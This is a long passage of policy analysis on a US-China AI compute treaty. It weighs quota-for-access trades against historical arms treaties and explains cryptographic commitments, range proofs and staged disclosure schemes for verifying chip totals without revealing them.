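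Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but critics have attacked the company's motives and its certainty. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply in a Chinese state newspaper, complains that the company proposed slowing China down instead of advocating dialogue. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and accuses it of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

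### The case for yielding part of it

A large ratio in compute gives a small lead in time. If both countries' compute grew at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, a ratio of 7 would mean that China has as much compute today as the United States had about 20 months ago. A ratio of 5 would mean a lead of about 16 months, and a ratio of 3.3 a lead of one year. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months corresponds to ratios between 3.3 and 11, so on this crude conversion the United States could let a ratio of 7 fall by half and still reach the lower end.

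The conversion wrongly assumes that better models follow directly from more compute. Anthropic puts the current American lead in models at "at least several months", although the compute ratio implies nearly two years. The company blames smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, the United States loses more of its lead through these channels than it would by conceding a few points of quota. Inspectors who could find smuggled and rented chips would then protect the lead even as the official ratio fell. They could do little about distillation, which leaves almost no physical trace. The conversion would also stop working once a treaty froze both sides' holdings, because the weaker party would never reach the leader's earlier total.

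Anthropic's worry about a close race can also support a treaty. Companies rush when they think a rival might overtake them without warning. A leader that could see its rival's large training runs would have less reason to rush, even with a smaller lead. But that benefit requires inspecting what the chips are doing, and mutual inspections would expose American algorithms as well.

The case for trading away some of the lead also depends on whether the leader expects it to grow or shrink. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors call the lead fragile, because the electricity grid, building permits and political opposition are slowing American construction. A leader that expected its advantage to shrink should trade some of it early. But recent figures suggest the American lead may grow. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026,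 and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. American officials who believe this will prefer to wait before making a trade.

Waiting can hurt the leader, because a weaker party may refuse any treaty that locks in a large gap. When the missile freeze proposed in 1964 came to nothing, the United States had several times as many strategic missiles as the Soviet Union. By 1972, when Moscow accepted limits, it had caught up in numbers. Clarke similarly thinks China may wait for parity before it considers arms control. A leader with a huge advantage may therefore fail to get a treaty even though it has the most to offer.

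### What past leaders gave up, and for what

Three arms treaties set unequal limits or required unequal cuts, but the leader did not clearly accept smaller numbers in return for access in any of them.

| | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal terms | Battleship tonnage: 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | Land-based missile launchers: about 1,618 Soviet, 1,054 American. Submarine launchers: up to 950 and 710 | Missiles destroyed: 1,846 Soviet, 846 American, leaving none on either side |
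| What offset the inequality | A freeze on new fortifications in much of the Pacific | American advantages in bombers and multiple warheads, which the agreement did not limit | Removal of American missiles in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union within minutes |
| How the parties checked | Notices of new ships, and ordinary intelligence | Satellites and other national technical means | On-site inspections for 13 years, as well as satellites |

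Japan went to Washington asking for 70 per cent of American tonnage and accepted 60. In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, Britain accepted a similar limit in Hong Kong, and Japan accepted one on several of its own islands. Japan also kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, which the first American proposal would have scrapped. The freeze on bases was a large gain for Japan. By a rule of thumb of the period, a fleet lost a tenth of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it sailed from its base. Hawaii is about 3,400 nautical miles from Japan, so by that rule an American fleet sailing from there would have arrived with the equivalent of about 345,000 tons, not far above Japan's 315,000.

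The Americans kept their lead in numbers and gave up much of their ability to use it near Japan. An equivalent compute treaty would let the United States keep more chips but restrict their use, for example by capping the size of its training runs. China would then need to check how American chips were being used. That would reverse the usual request for access, and the United States would probably lose more from transparency than China would.

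The conference also showed how a weaker party can lose when its rival learns too much. American codebreakers read a cable of 28 November 1921 in which Tokyo told its delegates to accept 60 per cent if necessary, provided they obtained the freeze on bases, so the American side could hold out for 60. The cable revealed Japan's negotiating limit rather than its fleet, which was no secret, but a count of chips could have a similar effect if it showed how badly China needed a larger quota. Japan later demanded equality, announced at the end of 1934 that it would leave, and was bound by the ratio until the end of 1936.

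In SALT I the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, although it had more than twice as many warheads. The United States had no plans to build more launchers during the five-year agreement, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so Washington gave up little by agreeing to a freeze. Moscow wanted limits on missile defences, where it feared American technology, and got them in a separate treaty signed the same day. Both sides could already count silos by satellite, so neither had to offer the other a higher launcher limit in return for access.

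The unequal numbers were hard to defend at home. When Congress approved the agreement, Senator Henry Jackson added an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. An American president who let the compute ratio fall would face the same kind of criticism. Senators could see the smaller ratio at once, but most of them might never read the inspection reports that showed the value of access.

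The INF Treaty comes closest to a leader accepting a narrower lead in return for access, because the Soviet Union had more missiles, made the larger cut and also admitted inspectors. But it gave up both numbers and secrecy, rather than trading part of its lead to see more of the United States. Washington had sought zero missiles on both sides since 1981 and began deploying its own in Europe in 1983, so Moscow could bargain for their removal. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and a lighter military burden.

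In one respect the exchange ran the other way, because lower numbers reduced the need for access. An earlier version of the deal would have let each side keep 100 warheads on missiles outside Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give those up too, and the United States then relaxed some of its inspection demands. Under a total ban, one missile anywhere proves a violation, so inspectors don't have to work out whether it is the 100th or the 101st. A compute quota wouldn't simplify inspection in this way, because both countries would still hold millions of chips.

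## Can a ceiling be verified without revealing the total?

Because a quota only sets a maximum, a party could in principle prove that its declared chips stayed under the limit and reveal nothing else. A weaker party would then keep some of the ambiguity it values, and a leader that plans for the worst case would lose little.

Cryptographers have had the main tools for proving that a hidden total is within a ceiling since the early 1990s. The host would give the other side each site's chip count in a coded form that the host could not change later. The other side would combine these into a coded total, and the host would prove that the total does not exceed the ceiling without revealing it. Inspectors would then count the chips at a few randomly chosen sites to check the host's figures.

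### Sealing and adding the counts

The code is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a number now and lets its owner reveal it later without changing it. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, defines the commitment to a number s as

E(s, t) = gˢ × hᵗ mod p

Here p is a very large prime, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The numbers g and h are public. The host picks a secret random value t for each commitment. To open a commitment, the host reveals s and t, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

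The random value makes every possible result equally likely, whatever the count, so even a rival with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the count from E alone. This matters to a government that expects the other side to store its declarations and attack the code decades later. The protection against cheating is weaker. A host could open a commitment as a false count if it knew which power of g gives h. With large enough numbers, nobody can work this out on existing computers, but a large quantum computer could. A state that secretly built one could falsify its own counts, though it still couldn't read its rival's. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them together by a coin-flipping procedure. Two rival governments would presumably prefer the coin-flipping procedure.

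Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. A toy case with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3 shows this.

| | Chip count | Random value | Calculation | Commitment (remainder after dividing by 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 3 | 2 | 2³ × 3² = 72 | 3 |
| Site B | 5 | 4 | 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592 | 16 |
| Both sites | 8 | 6 | 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624 | 2 |

The other side receives only the 3 and the 16. It multiplies them to get 48, which leaves a remainder of 2, the commitment to 8 chips with random value 6. The other side has now computed the coded national total itself, without learning the count at either site.

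Raising a commitment to a power multiplies the hidden count by that power. The host could commit separately to the number of each chip model, and the other side could apply the treaty's conversion rates itself. If an older chip counts as half an H100, the other side would double the hidden H100 count and add the older chips' count unchanged, giving a coded total in half-H100s. The proof would then cover H100-equivalents without revealing the mix of models, which is probably the most damaging detail for China to disclose.

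Numbers this small still hide the counts but don't stop the host from cheating. Since 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, which is h, the host can also open the combined commitment as 5 chips with random value 5. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so a country with 19 chips could publish the same commitment as a country with 8. Real systems avoid both problems by using numbers too large to search.

### Proving that 8 is at most 10

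Suppose the ceiling is 10 chips and the host has 8. The host has to prove that the unused part of its quota, 2 chips, is not negative. The other side can compute the commitment to the unused part itself. It takes the remainder of 2¹⁰, which is 12, and divides it by the coded total, which is 2, to get 6.

The host then writes the unused part in binary, as 0010, and makes a separate commitment to each of the four digits. It proves that each commitment contains either a 0 or a 1 without showing which. The other side checks that the four commitments, weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1, combine to give the 6 it has already calculated. This is called a range proof. Binary digits cannot make a negative number, so the total cannot be above 10. If the host had 12 chips, the unused part would be minus 2, which in a full-sized system turns into a number too large for a short string of digits to produce. In the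 toy system it turns into 9, or 1001, so the toy proof would wrongly accept a total of 12.

Each site also needs its own range proof. Without one, the host could invent a site with minus 500,000 chips to bring its total under the ceiling. A Bitcoin exchange could cheat in the same way when proving that it can pay its customers, by inserting fake accounts with negative balances. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for proving solvency that uses range proofs to prevent this.

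Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* presents a method for making very short proofs, mainly as a way to hide the amounts in cryptocurrency payments. A range proof for a 32-bit number, which can be as large as four billion, takes 19 elements of about 32 bytes each, or roughly 600 bytes. One combined proof for 128 sites would take about a kilobyte. The method also needs no trusted setup, the preparatory step in some rival systems that could let a dishonest party forge proofs later. Its commercial use is some reassurance, but Bünz and colleagues later had to correct an error in the published work that the security firm Trail of Bits had reported. Each government would want its own experts to check the mathematics and the software before relying on either.

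### What an opened site gives away

A range proof shows only that the numbers the host wrote down add up to no more than the ceiling. To check whether those numbers are true, inspectors have to open some commitments and count the chips in the buildings. The host must hand over every commitment before the two sides draw the sites at random, or it could record honest counts only at the sites it expects inspectors to visit.

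Each site that inspectors open reveals something about the total to the other side. If they open 20 of 100 sites and find an average of 20,000 chips, they will estimate that the country has about two million. The table shows how accurate that estimate would be if sites varied widely in size, with a standard deviation equal to the average. It also repeats the earlier example in which five of the 100 sites are in breach.

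| Sites opened, out of 100 | Chance of reaching at least one of the five sites in breach | Typical error in the estimate of the national total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 30% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 40 | 93% | 12% |

The United States would learn more from inspecting even ten sites than it can now learn from outside, since the most detailed public estimate of China's compute ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors drew a new sample of 20 sites every quarter, they would see about 59 different sites in a year, and their typical error would fall to about 8 per cent. Adding empty sites to the list would make their estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because the average compute per site would fall as the number of sites rose.

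A ceiling allows a less revealing check, because a host that declares too many chips harms only itself. Inspectors need to check that every chip has a record, but not that every recorded chip exists. Auditors who suspect unrecorded stock in a warehouse take items from the shelves and look for them in the books. Inspectors could do the same by picking chips in a hall at random and asking the host to open the record for each. If 5 per cent of the chips had no record, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. The host could put up screens so the inspectors never saw how far the racks extended. This would protect the total much better than opening whole sites, though inspectors would have to be sure that the screens hid only recorded chips.

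### Tying a record to a chip

All of this assumes that inspectors can tell which record belongs to which chip. A serial number on the casing is easy to copy, so a host could give two chips the same number and show the same record for both. A secret key inside each chip would be harder to copy, but a state might still extract it.

The inspecting side could give the host exactly as many tamper-evident tags as the quota allows and let the host attach them to its chips. Any chip without a tag would be a violation, and only the host would know how many tags it had left. If inspectors tagged every chip themselves, they would learn the total on the first round. The system would need hardly any cryptography, but its security would depend on whether the host could forge a tag, or move one from a chip in a secret hall to a chip that inspectors were about to see.

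Future chips could enforce the link themselves by running only with a signed permission, which the treaty body would issue only for recorded chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a circuit that checks such signatures with about 9,000 logic gates, a tiny part of a modern processor. Harack and colleagues note that chips with any new feature of this kind would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute. They also note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so inspection could not settle Beijing's suspicions of American chips.

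Nuclear weapons offer a better starting point than chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a system based on the inventories the American and Russian militaries already keep. Both have strong reasons to keep them accurate, because a lost warhead is a danger to its owner and foreign intelligence might detect false records. AI chips belong to many private companies, fail often and are not dangerous to lose. The owners of smuggled chips also have good reason to keep no records. A state would therefore have to build an honest register before it could commit to one.

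### Chips that never enter the sum

Like random visits to declared sites, the scheme cannot find undeclared chips. A party with a quota of three million chips could declare two million, hide another two million, and still produce a valid proof of compliance.

Hiding the total also makes undeclared chips harder to find, because the other side has no declared figure to compare with what is known about production, imports and smuggling. If a state declared two million chips and the evidence pointed to 2.8 million, inspectors would ask where the other 800,000 were.

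A second range proof could restore part of the comparison. The host would prove that its total is at least, say, 2.3 million chips as well as at most three million. The other side would then know that the declared figure was not absurdly low, while the exact total would stay hidden within a range of 700,000 chips. Negotiators could set the width of that range as they set the quota. A narrower range would mean deeper inspection, so a party might ask for extra compute in return.

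### How much there is left to hide

Much of the information is available without the host's consent, from satellites, energy monitoring, and the customs and financial data that Wasil and colleagues also list. Chipmakers' sales put a rough limit on how many chips a country could have bought. These sources leave uncertain how many chips are in each building, what the smaller sites contain, how many chips were smuggled in, and how many have failed.

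Commitments could hide the total, but other parts of a treaty could still reveal it. Two million H100-equivalents running at full power would draw about two gigawatts, or about one kilowatt each. Harack and colleagues note that even aggregate power readings allow an accurate estimate of how much compute a site has used. If a treaty put meters in declared sites to check on training runs, keeping the total secret would require the readings to stay inside sealed equipment that reported only whether the readings complied with the rules.

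The uncertainty that remains after a range proof may still be valuable. Suppose China has two million H100-equivalents and a quota of 3.6 million, and American analysts think any total from 1.8 to 4.8 million is equally likely. Their average guess is 3.3 million. A range proof would rule out totals above the quota and lower that guess to 2.7 million, while a declared total would lower it to two million. If China had no undeclared chips, an American planner who wanted twice China's highest plausible total would need 9.6 million H100-equivalents before the proof and 7.2 million after it. Knowing the exact total might not reassure a cautious planner much more, because China could lawfully grow to 3.6 million.

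A party that fears looking weak most wants to hide how far below the ceiling it is. If Washington learned that China was using little more than half its quota, it could conclude that export controls were working and tighten them. It could also argue for a smaller quota when the treaty came up for renewal, or expect China to give way sooner in a crisis. Britain resisted French inspection in the 1930s out of a similar fear. A party close to its ceiling may also want secrecy, to keep its rival from learning how strong it is.

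That second motive helps protect weak parties. A party can open its own commitment at any time, so one with many chips could always prove that it had at least three million. If every strong party did so, silence would show that a party was weak. Secrecy lasts only while some strong parties also prefer to stay silent, as they do in Slantchev's model of states that feign weakness.

Under this scheme both sides hide their totals, but the United States gains little because outsiders can already estimate most of its compute. Most of the benefit would go to China. Disclosing a national total would hurt China more than the United States, and the scheme narrows that difference instead of compensating China for it. Random checks still require letting inspectors into Chinese buildings, and the scheme does less to reduce the harm to China from that.

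### Known hardware in an unknown place

Commitments can hide how many chips a site has, but inspectors still need a list of sites to choose from, and some governments would object to that list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects chip users to worry that disclosing locations would help spies and saboteurs. It also notes that nearly all states have told international inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that parties to the INF Treaty, START and New START told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A register of commercial data centres should be easier to accept than those disclosures, though military AI hardware that has to survive an attack is a harder case.

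For such hardware, Harack and colleagues propose data centres built inside standard shipping containers. Both sides would first inspect the container at a shared facility to establish exactly which chips it held and how they were connected. They would then seal it and switch on tamper sensors, after which the host could move it anywhere. The sensors would keep reporting through the host's own network, which would disguise where the signals came from. The host could cut the connection, but the other side would notice, and the treaty could require the host to bring in any container that had been silent for too long.

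They identify three problems. The first is that the sensor data might reveal where the containers are. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, note exactly when each container detected it, and calculate the containers' positions from a few such events. Shielding, less precise sensors and strict checks on the software that reads the data would make this harder. The second problem is repairs, because nobody could replace a failed chip without taking the container back for another inspection. The host might have to carry spare capacity or accept that each container would slowly lose performance. Finally, militaries may refuse to let even coded records of their computations leave the container, and the other side would then have to accept much vaguer data.

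Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative but suggest one arrangement in which it might help keep the peace. If both governments thought that developing AI models could shift the balance of power but running finished ones could not, they could allow hidden containers only for running models and keep development in large data centres at known addresses. A state that broke the treaty would put its development sites at risk of attack, while its rival would still have some working AI after a first strike.

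Both sides would know how many chips the containers hold, because each container passes through a facility where they count its contents. But the containers might make it easier to hide undeclared chips, because satellite images of an unfamiliar container with a large power supply would not show whether inspectors had ever seen it. Random challenges that required the host to show the seal of the nearest declared container within a few hours might help, but each challenge would reveal one location.

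### What anyone has built

The mathematics for proving that a hidden total is below a ceiling is in everyday use, but nobody appears to have published a design that applies it to a national total of AI chips. The AI proposals use commitments mainly to check workloads. Harack and colleagues outline an approach in which a data centre issues a stream of commitments to its data, which a jointly controlled facility later checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on sampling such records. Its tentative plan B is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

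The hardware that would produce trustworthy records is further behind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could confirm that a set of chips had always complied with a rule without revealing anything else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a more cautious estimate, that building a high standard of protection against physical attack into such devices "could take several years".

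The closest thing to a working system comes from nuclear arms control. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces. Perry has built a full prototype for warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner sends the other side a commitment to the new record, with a proof that the change complies with the treaty. At agreed intervals each side can ask the other to open parts of a few records. Until then the commitments hide even the number of warheads. The prototype combines an American and a Russian coding standard, so that a weakness hidden in one would not break the system. A version for Beijing would probably need a Chinese standard as well.

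Each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare on a rented server and less than 25 milliseconds to check. That would be fast enough for chips. If 15 per cent of 2.8 million chips failed each year and each failure needed a new record, the host would send about 1,150 updates a day, which 30 such servers could handle. But anyone who knew the usual failure rate could estimate the total from the number of updates, so the host would have to mix in dummy updates or send updates in fixed batches. Perry acknowledges a similar leak for warheads, since a satellite might see a convoy leave a base just as a new commitment arrives.

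A team that included Perry showed a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023, but no government has used the system under a treaty. The prototype's rules apply to individual warheads, limiting where each may go and how long a journey may take, so a cap on the whole stockpile would need a separate proof about the total.

For AI, the nearest practical test involved code and data. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from several of them without seeing each other's data. The exercise tested whether institutions would trust jointly inspected software, but all the participants wanted it to work. Two allied governments could run a similar trial on chips without waiting for a treaty. Each would commit to the chip counts at a few dozen data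 centres, falsify some of them, and see whether the other's inspectors could find the false counts and how closely they could guess the total.

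## Does disclosure in stages make the trade safer?

A party that trades access for quota gives up information it can't take back in return for quota the other side can withdraw. If the treaty collapses a year after inspectors received a list of data centres, the rival government keeps the list, but the extra quota ends with the treaty. Iran was in this position after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. The party that discloses first therefore bears more of the risk of a collapse.

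Some secrets lose their value quickly. The world's AI compute is growing so fast that a two-year-old count of a country's chips is a poor guide to its current strength. Algorithms also go out of date quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), report that each year developers have needed about a third as much computation as the year before to train a model of the same ability. But the address of a military data centre may remain useful to an enemy for decades. A quota increase is only partly reversible. Once the weaker party has filled a larger quota with chips, the leader can stop selling it more but can't take back those already running.

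### Small steps, and the last one

Thomas Schelling suggested dividing such bargains into parts. He imagined two parties who each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first has to trust the other. If they alternate small donations instead, each can test the other's good faith while risking no more than one instalment.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies how far cooperation in stages can go when neither side can reverse a step. In the model, two players each choose a level of cooperation that they can raise but never lower. Raising it reduces a player's own payoff and increases the other's. A player can punish the other only by refusing to go further, so each takes its next step only if it would gain more from the other's later steps than from refusing.

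Suppose each unit of openness lowers the provider's payoff by 1 a year and raises the other side's by 2, and both sides value next year's payoffs at nine-tenths of this year's. A party that skips a step avoids losing 1 per unit but forgoes the other's next step, which is worth 1.8 per unit. Each step can therefore be as small as 56 per cent of the one before and still deter cheating. If full openness is 100 units, the parties can safely open at most 44 in the first year, followed by 25, 14, 8 and 4. They will have opened about 95 per cent after five years and will keep getting closer to full openness without reaching it.

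Lockwood and Thomas show that if payoffs change smoothly, cooperation stops strictly below the level that would be best for both players, however patient they are. Near that level, another step brings little net gain. Because that gain also comes later, the promise of another step can't persuade a player to take the present one.

If a schedule has a fixed final step, the party due to take it has no reason to do so, because nothing follows. The other party foresees this and has no reason to take the step before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. In practice, governments also care about their reputations and other dealings. Under a compute treaty, the leader can withdraw at least the unused part of a quota, a safeguard the model lacks.

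Investment may also make the trade safer. Chisik (1998) modelled trade agreements in which firms build capacity to serve a particular partner. Those sunk costs raise the penalty for breaking the agreement, so cooperation starts slowly but keeps improving. A weaker party that built data centres to use its larger quota would have a similar stake in the treaty if the chips depended on its rival for supply or permission to run. Chips that worked without the rival would instead make leaving more attractive, as Davidson argues about Plan A.

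### Declaring everything at the start, opening it piece by piece

A state that discloses in stages can lie by writing each new declaration to match what the other side has already discovered. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way to prevent this in talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons, but North Korea feared that this would serve as a target list if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the full declaration at the start but hand over only a cryptographic commitment to it, then open the declaration site by site as the talks advanced.

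Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over the country. Each point has a coded record that either gives the details of a site or states that nothing is there. A hash function turns each record into a short code, then combines the codes in pairs, repeating this until one code remains after 18 rounds. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The final code is short enough for diplomats to carry on a piece of paper.

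To open a site, the state reveals its record and 18 other codes, one from each round. The other side checks that these lead to the final code, but learns nothing about the other points. Records can also have layers, so a state could reveal a site's location and type first and its warhead count only before a visit. Each inspection tests what the state originally recorded, and each success gives the other side more reason to believe the parts not yet revealed. The test is strongest if the inspecting side picks the sites at random, though North Korea might prefer to start with those already known.

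The design also helps with undeclared sites. If American satellites detected suspicious activity somewhere, Washington could name the coordinates and North Korea would have to reveal what its declaration said about that location. Both sides could wait for the scheduled inspection if the declaration listed a site there, and inspectors would make a special visit if it didn't. A state that omitted a site would therefore risk exposure throughout the process.

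Random challenges would find only about one site per thousand tries, so useful challenges need intelligence, and each one shows the host where its rival has been looking. A host could also exploit the waiting period by listing hundreds of empty places as sites, so that many challenges led only to a delay. Capping the number of listed sites, or promptly visiting some of those challenged, would limit this.

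The proposal assumes that the hash function stays secure. Philippe and colleagues note that researchers broke an older one, SHA-1, by producing two documents with the same code. They propose combining functions that the two sides choose separately, so that the result is secure if either function is. They also assume that weapons stay where they are during a freeze, with satellites monitoring for movement. Above all, the proposal depends on the host admitting the special inspections, which the mathematics can't guarantee.

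Chips would break the second assumption because they fail often and can be moved in shipping containers. A register sealed in January could be wrong by March, so the owner would need to send a new commitment after each change, as in Perry's warhead system. A similar grid over China would have about eight million points and need 23 rounds, which is easy for a computer. But one square mile of Shenzhen could contain several data centres, so the grid would have to be finer.

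### Sohn's zones

In the early 1960s Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed dividing disclosure by territory. The Soviet Union wanted inspection to grow in proportion to disarmament, so that a 10 per cent cut in arms would bring 10 per cent more inspection, according to *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* (The Harvard Crimson, March 1961). The American programme *Freedom From War* (1961) required inspectors to check both that states destroyed the agreed number of weapons and that they kept no more than each stage allowed. Inspectors would have to look at the remaining weapons, which the Soviet government regarded as spying.

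Sohn suggested that each country spread its arms equally over ten zones, then disarm and open one zone at a time. If the other side chose which zone to open, a country could not gain by concentrating its weapons in a zone it expected to keep closed. A country that hid an illegal stock in one zone would face a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time five zones had opened, provided the stock stayed there.

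Meeting that condition would have taken many inspectors. The State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* found that by far the largest number would have to monitor transport for illegal movements out of the zones. The United States included a version of zonal inspection in the disarmament plan it presented at Geneva in 1962. Soviet negotiators didn't accept it, the talks on general disarmament failed, and neither government ever opened a zone.

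For compute, the idea has three weaknesses. About 100 containers could carry 10,000 H100-equivalents out of a zone before it opened, so most of the inspectors would again have to watch transport. If the zones were equal, the other side could also work out the national total at the first opening by multiplying the count by ten. Finally, Sohn's zones opened as they disarmed, so inspectors saw places with little left worth attacking, while an opened compute zone would still be full of working chips.

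### Five steps with a quota release at each

A compute treaty could instead stage disclosure by depth. Both sides would seal their full registers at the start, and at each step both would disclose the same kind of information before the leader transferred some quota. The schedule below uses the earlier invented example, in which the leader has a quota of 600,000 chips, the weaker party has 200,000, and one point is 8,000 chips. In that example, the weaker party lost 12 units from moderate inspection and the leader lost 3. Adding workload checks, with a device that hides unrelated secrets, raised those losses to 16 and 6.

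| Step | What both sides show | Weaker party's permanent loss so far | Leader's permanent loss so far | Points transferred so far | Ratio of quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | List of sites | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Records of each chip's type and location | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | Site visits | 12 | 3 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Workload checks | 16 | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

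Either side could leave after step 2 with fairly little loss. After step 3, China would have shown which restricted chips it holds, and Washington would keep that evidence even if the treaty ended the next day. Step 4 doubles the weaker party's loss, because that party would have to admit foreign officials to its buildings. The leader's last chance to leave with little loss comes after step 4, since half of its total loss comes from the workload checks. By then it would also have given up 64,000 chips of quota, which it could not quickly rebuild.

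Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the treaty collapses during the schedule, and that a collapse is equally likely after each of the five disclosures. If the weaker party had disclosed everything on the first day, it would lose 16 units in a collapse. Under the schedule, it would lose 7.6 on average. The average gap between the two sides' losses falls from 10 units to 5.5. Staging narrows this gap if the treaty collapses early, but not if it collapses after all five disclosures are complete. The United States left the Iran deal almost three years after signing it, when inspections were already in full operation.

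Staging can also make the deepest step harder to agree. On its own, step 5 gives the leader 5 units of assurance but loses it 3 in secrets. Each point the leader concedes loses it another 1.2 units, so it would concede at most about 1.7 points. The weaker party loses 4 units and gains 1 in assurance, so it needs 3 points. A package of all five steps would work, because the weaker party needs 11 points in total and the leader would concede up to 11.7. Bargaining one step at a time loses that deal, because the leader has already collected its gains from the earlier steps.

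The parties could agree on all five steps at signing and make the site visits conditional on the last transfer. If the leader then refused to release the final 3 points, the weaker party could stop the visits, which the leader values far more than those points. The parties could also avoid having a last step by renewing the quota each year in return for another year of workload checks.

### The stages in two published plans

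The MIRI draft describes six stages, presented as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first, the two governments issue joint declarations, disclose limited information about hardware, and make promises such as not being the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports give the location and capacity of data centres but not algorithms or model weights. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to check chip use. The agreement takes effect in the fourth, and the last two cover research on safe superintelligence and its eventual development.

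None of these stages gives a government quota in return for disclosure. Each government would list its data centres in the second stage, before either had accepted a limit. A weaker party with more to lose from disclosing its list would receive only goodwill and the other side's list in return.

Once the agreement takes effect, the draft moves much faster. It sets deadlines for registering clusters according to their size.

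| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | About 1 day or less |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | Under 12 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | Under 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | Under 2 years |

Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its size range would need to train a forbidden model. Disclosing the largest sites first also suits a secretive state, because satellites can already see them. But inspectors would arrive at major data centres on the first day, so the host would have to admit visitors almost as soon as it listed its sites.

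To discourage exit, the draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to give up or disable its monitored chips. A state that left would lose those chips as well as the secrecy of what it had already disclosed. Scher and colleagues concede that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes an early pause in AI training. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries publicly declare their compute and the world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes joint control of new chips, a search for existing ones and their transfer to data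 centres that the other side can audit.

In this plan, the weaker party gets its main benefit early, because the pause stops the leader from pulling further ahead. The leader accepts this before it has seen much of its rival's activity. The deepest disclosure comes later and probably hurts the leader more, because its companies have better algorithms to publish. The five-step schedule puts the risk on the weaker party instead, which must reveal something before each transfer.

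Any staged plan also needs a way to decide when a stage is complete. *Freedom From War* would have started each stage only after inspectors had verified the previous one and prepared for the next, so a government could delay the process by disputing either point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's compute. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to settle disagreements case by case. That may be true of Plan A as a whole, but a timetable of paired concessions could stall the first time governments dispute a chip count.

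### Whether there is time

Talks may use up much of the available time before the first step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts that the US-China dialogue on AI safety will take at least one to two years and produce several layers of cooperation instead of a single treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest technical exchange that excludes export controls. Excluding export controls would remove one of the main things the United States could offer in return for disclosure.

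A schedule of five six-month steps, begun after two years of talks, would end in about 2031. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. If the world's compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase about 20-fold during the two-and-a-half-year schedule, so fixed quotas would soon become very restrictive. If algorithms also kept improving at their recent rate, a rule that covered clusters of 16 H100s at signing would have to cover clusters of two H100s after two years.

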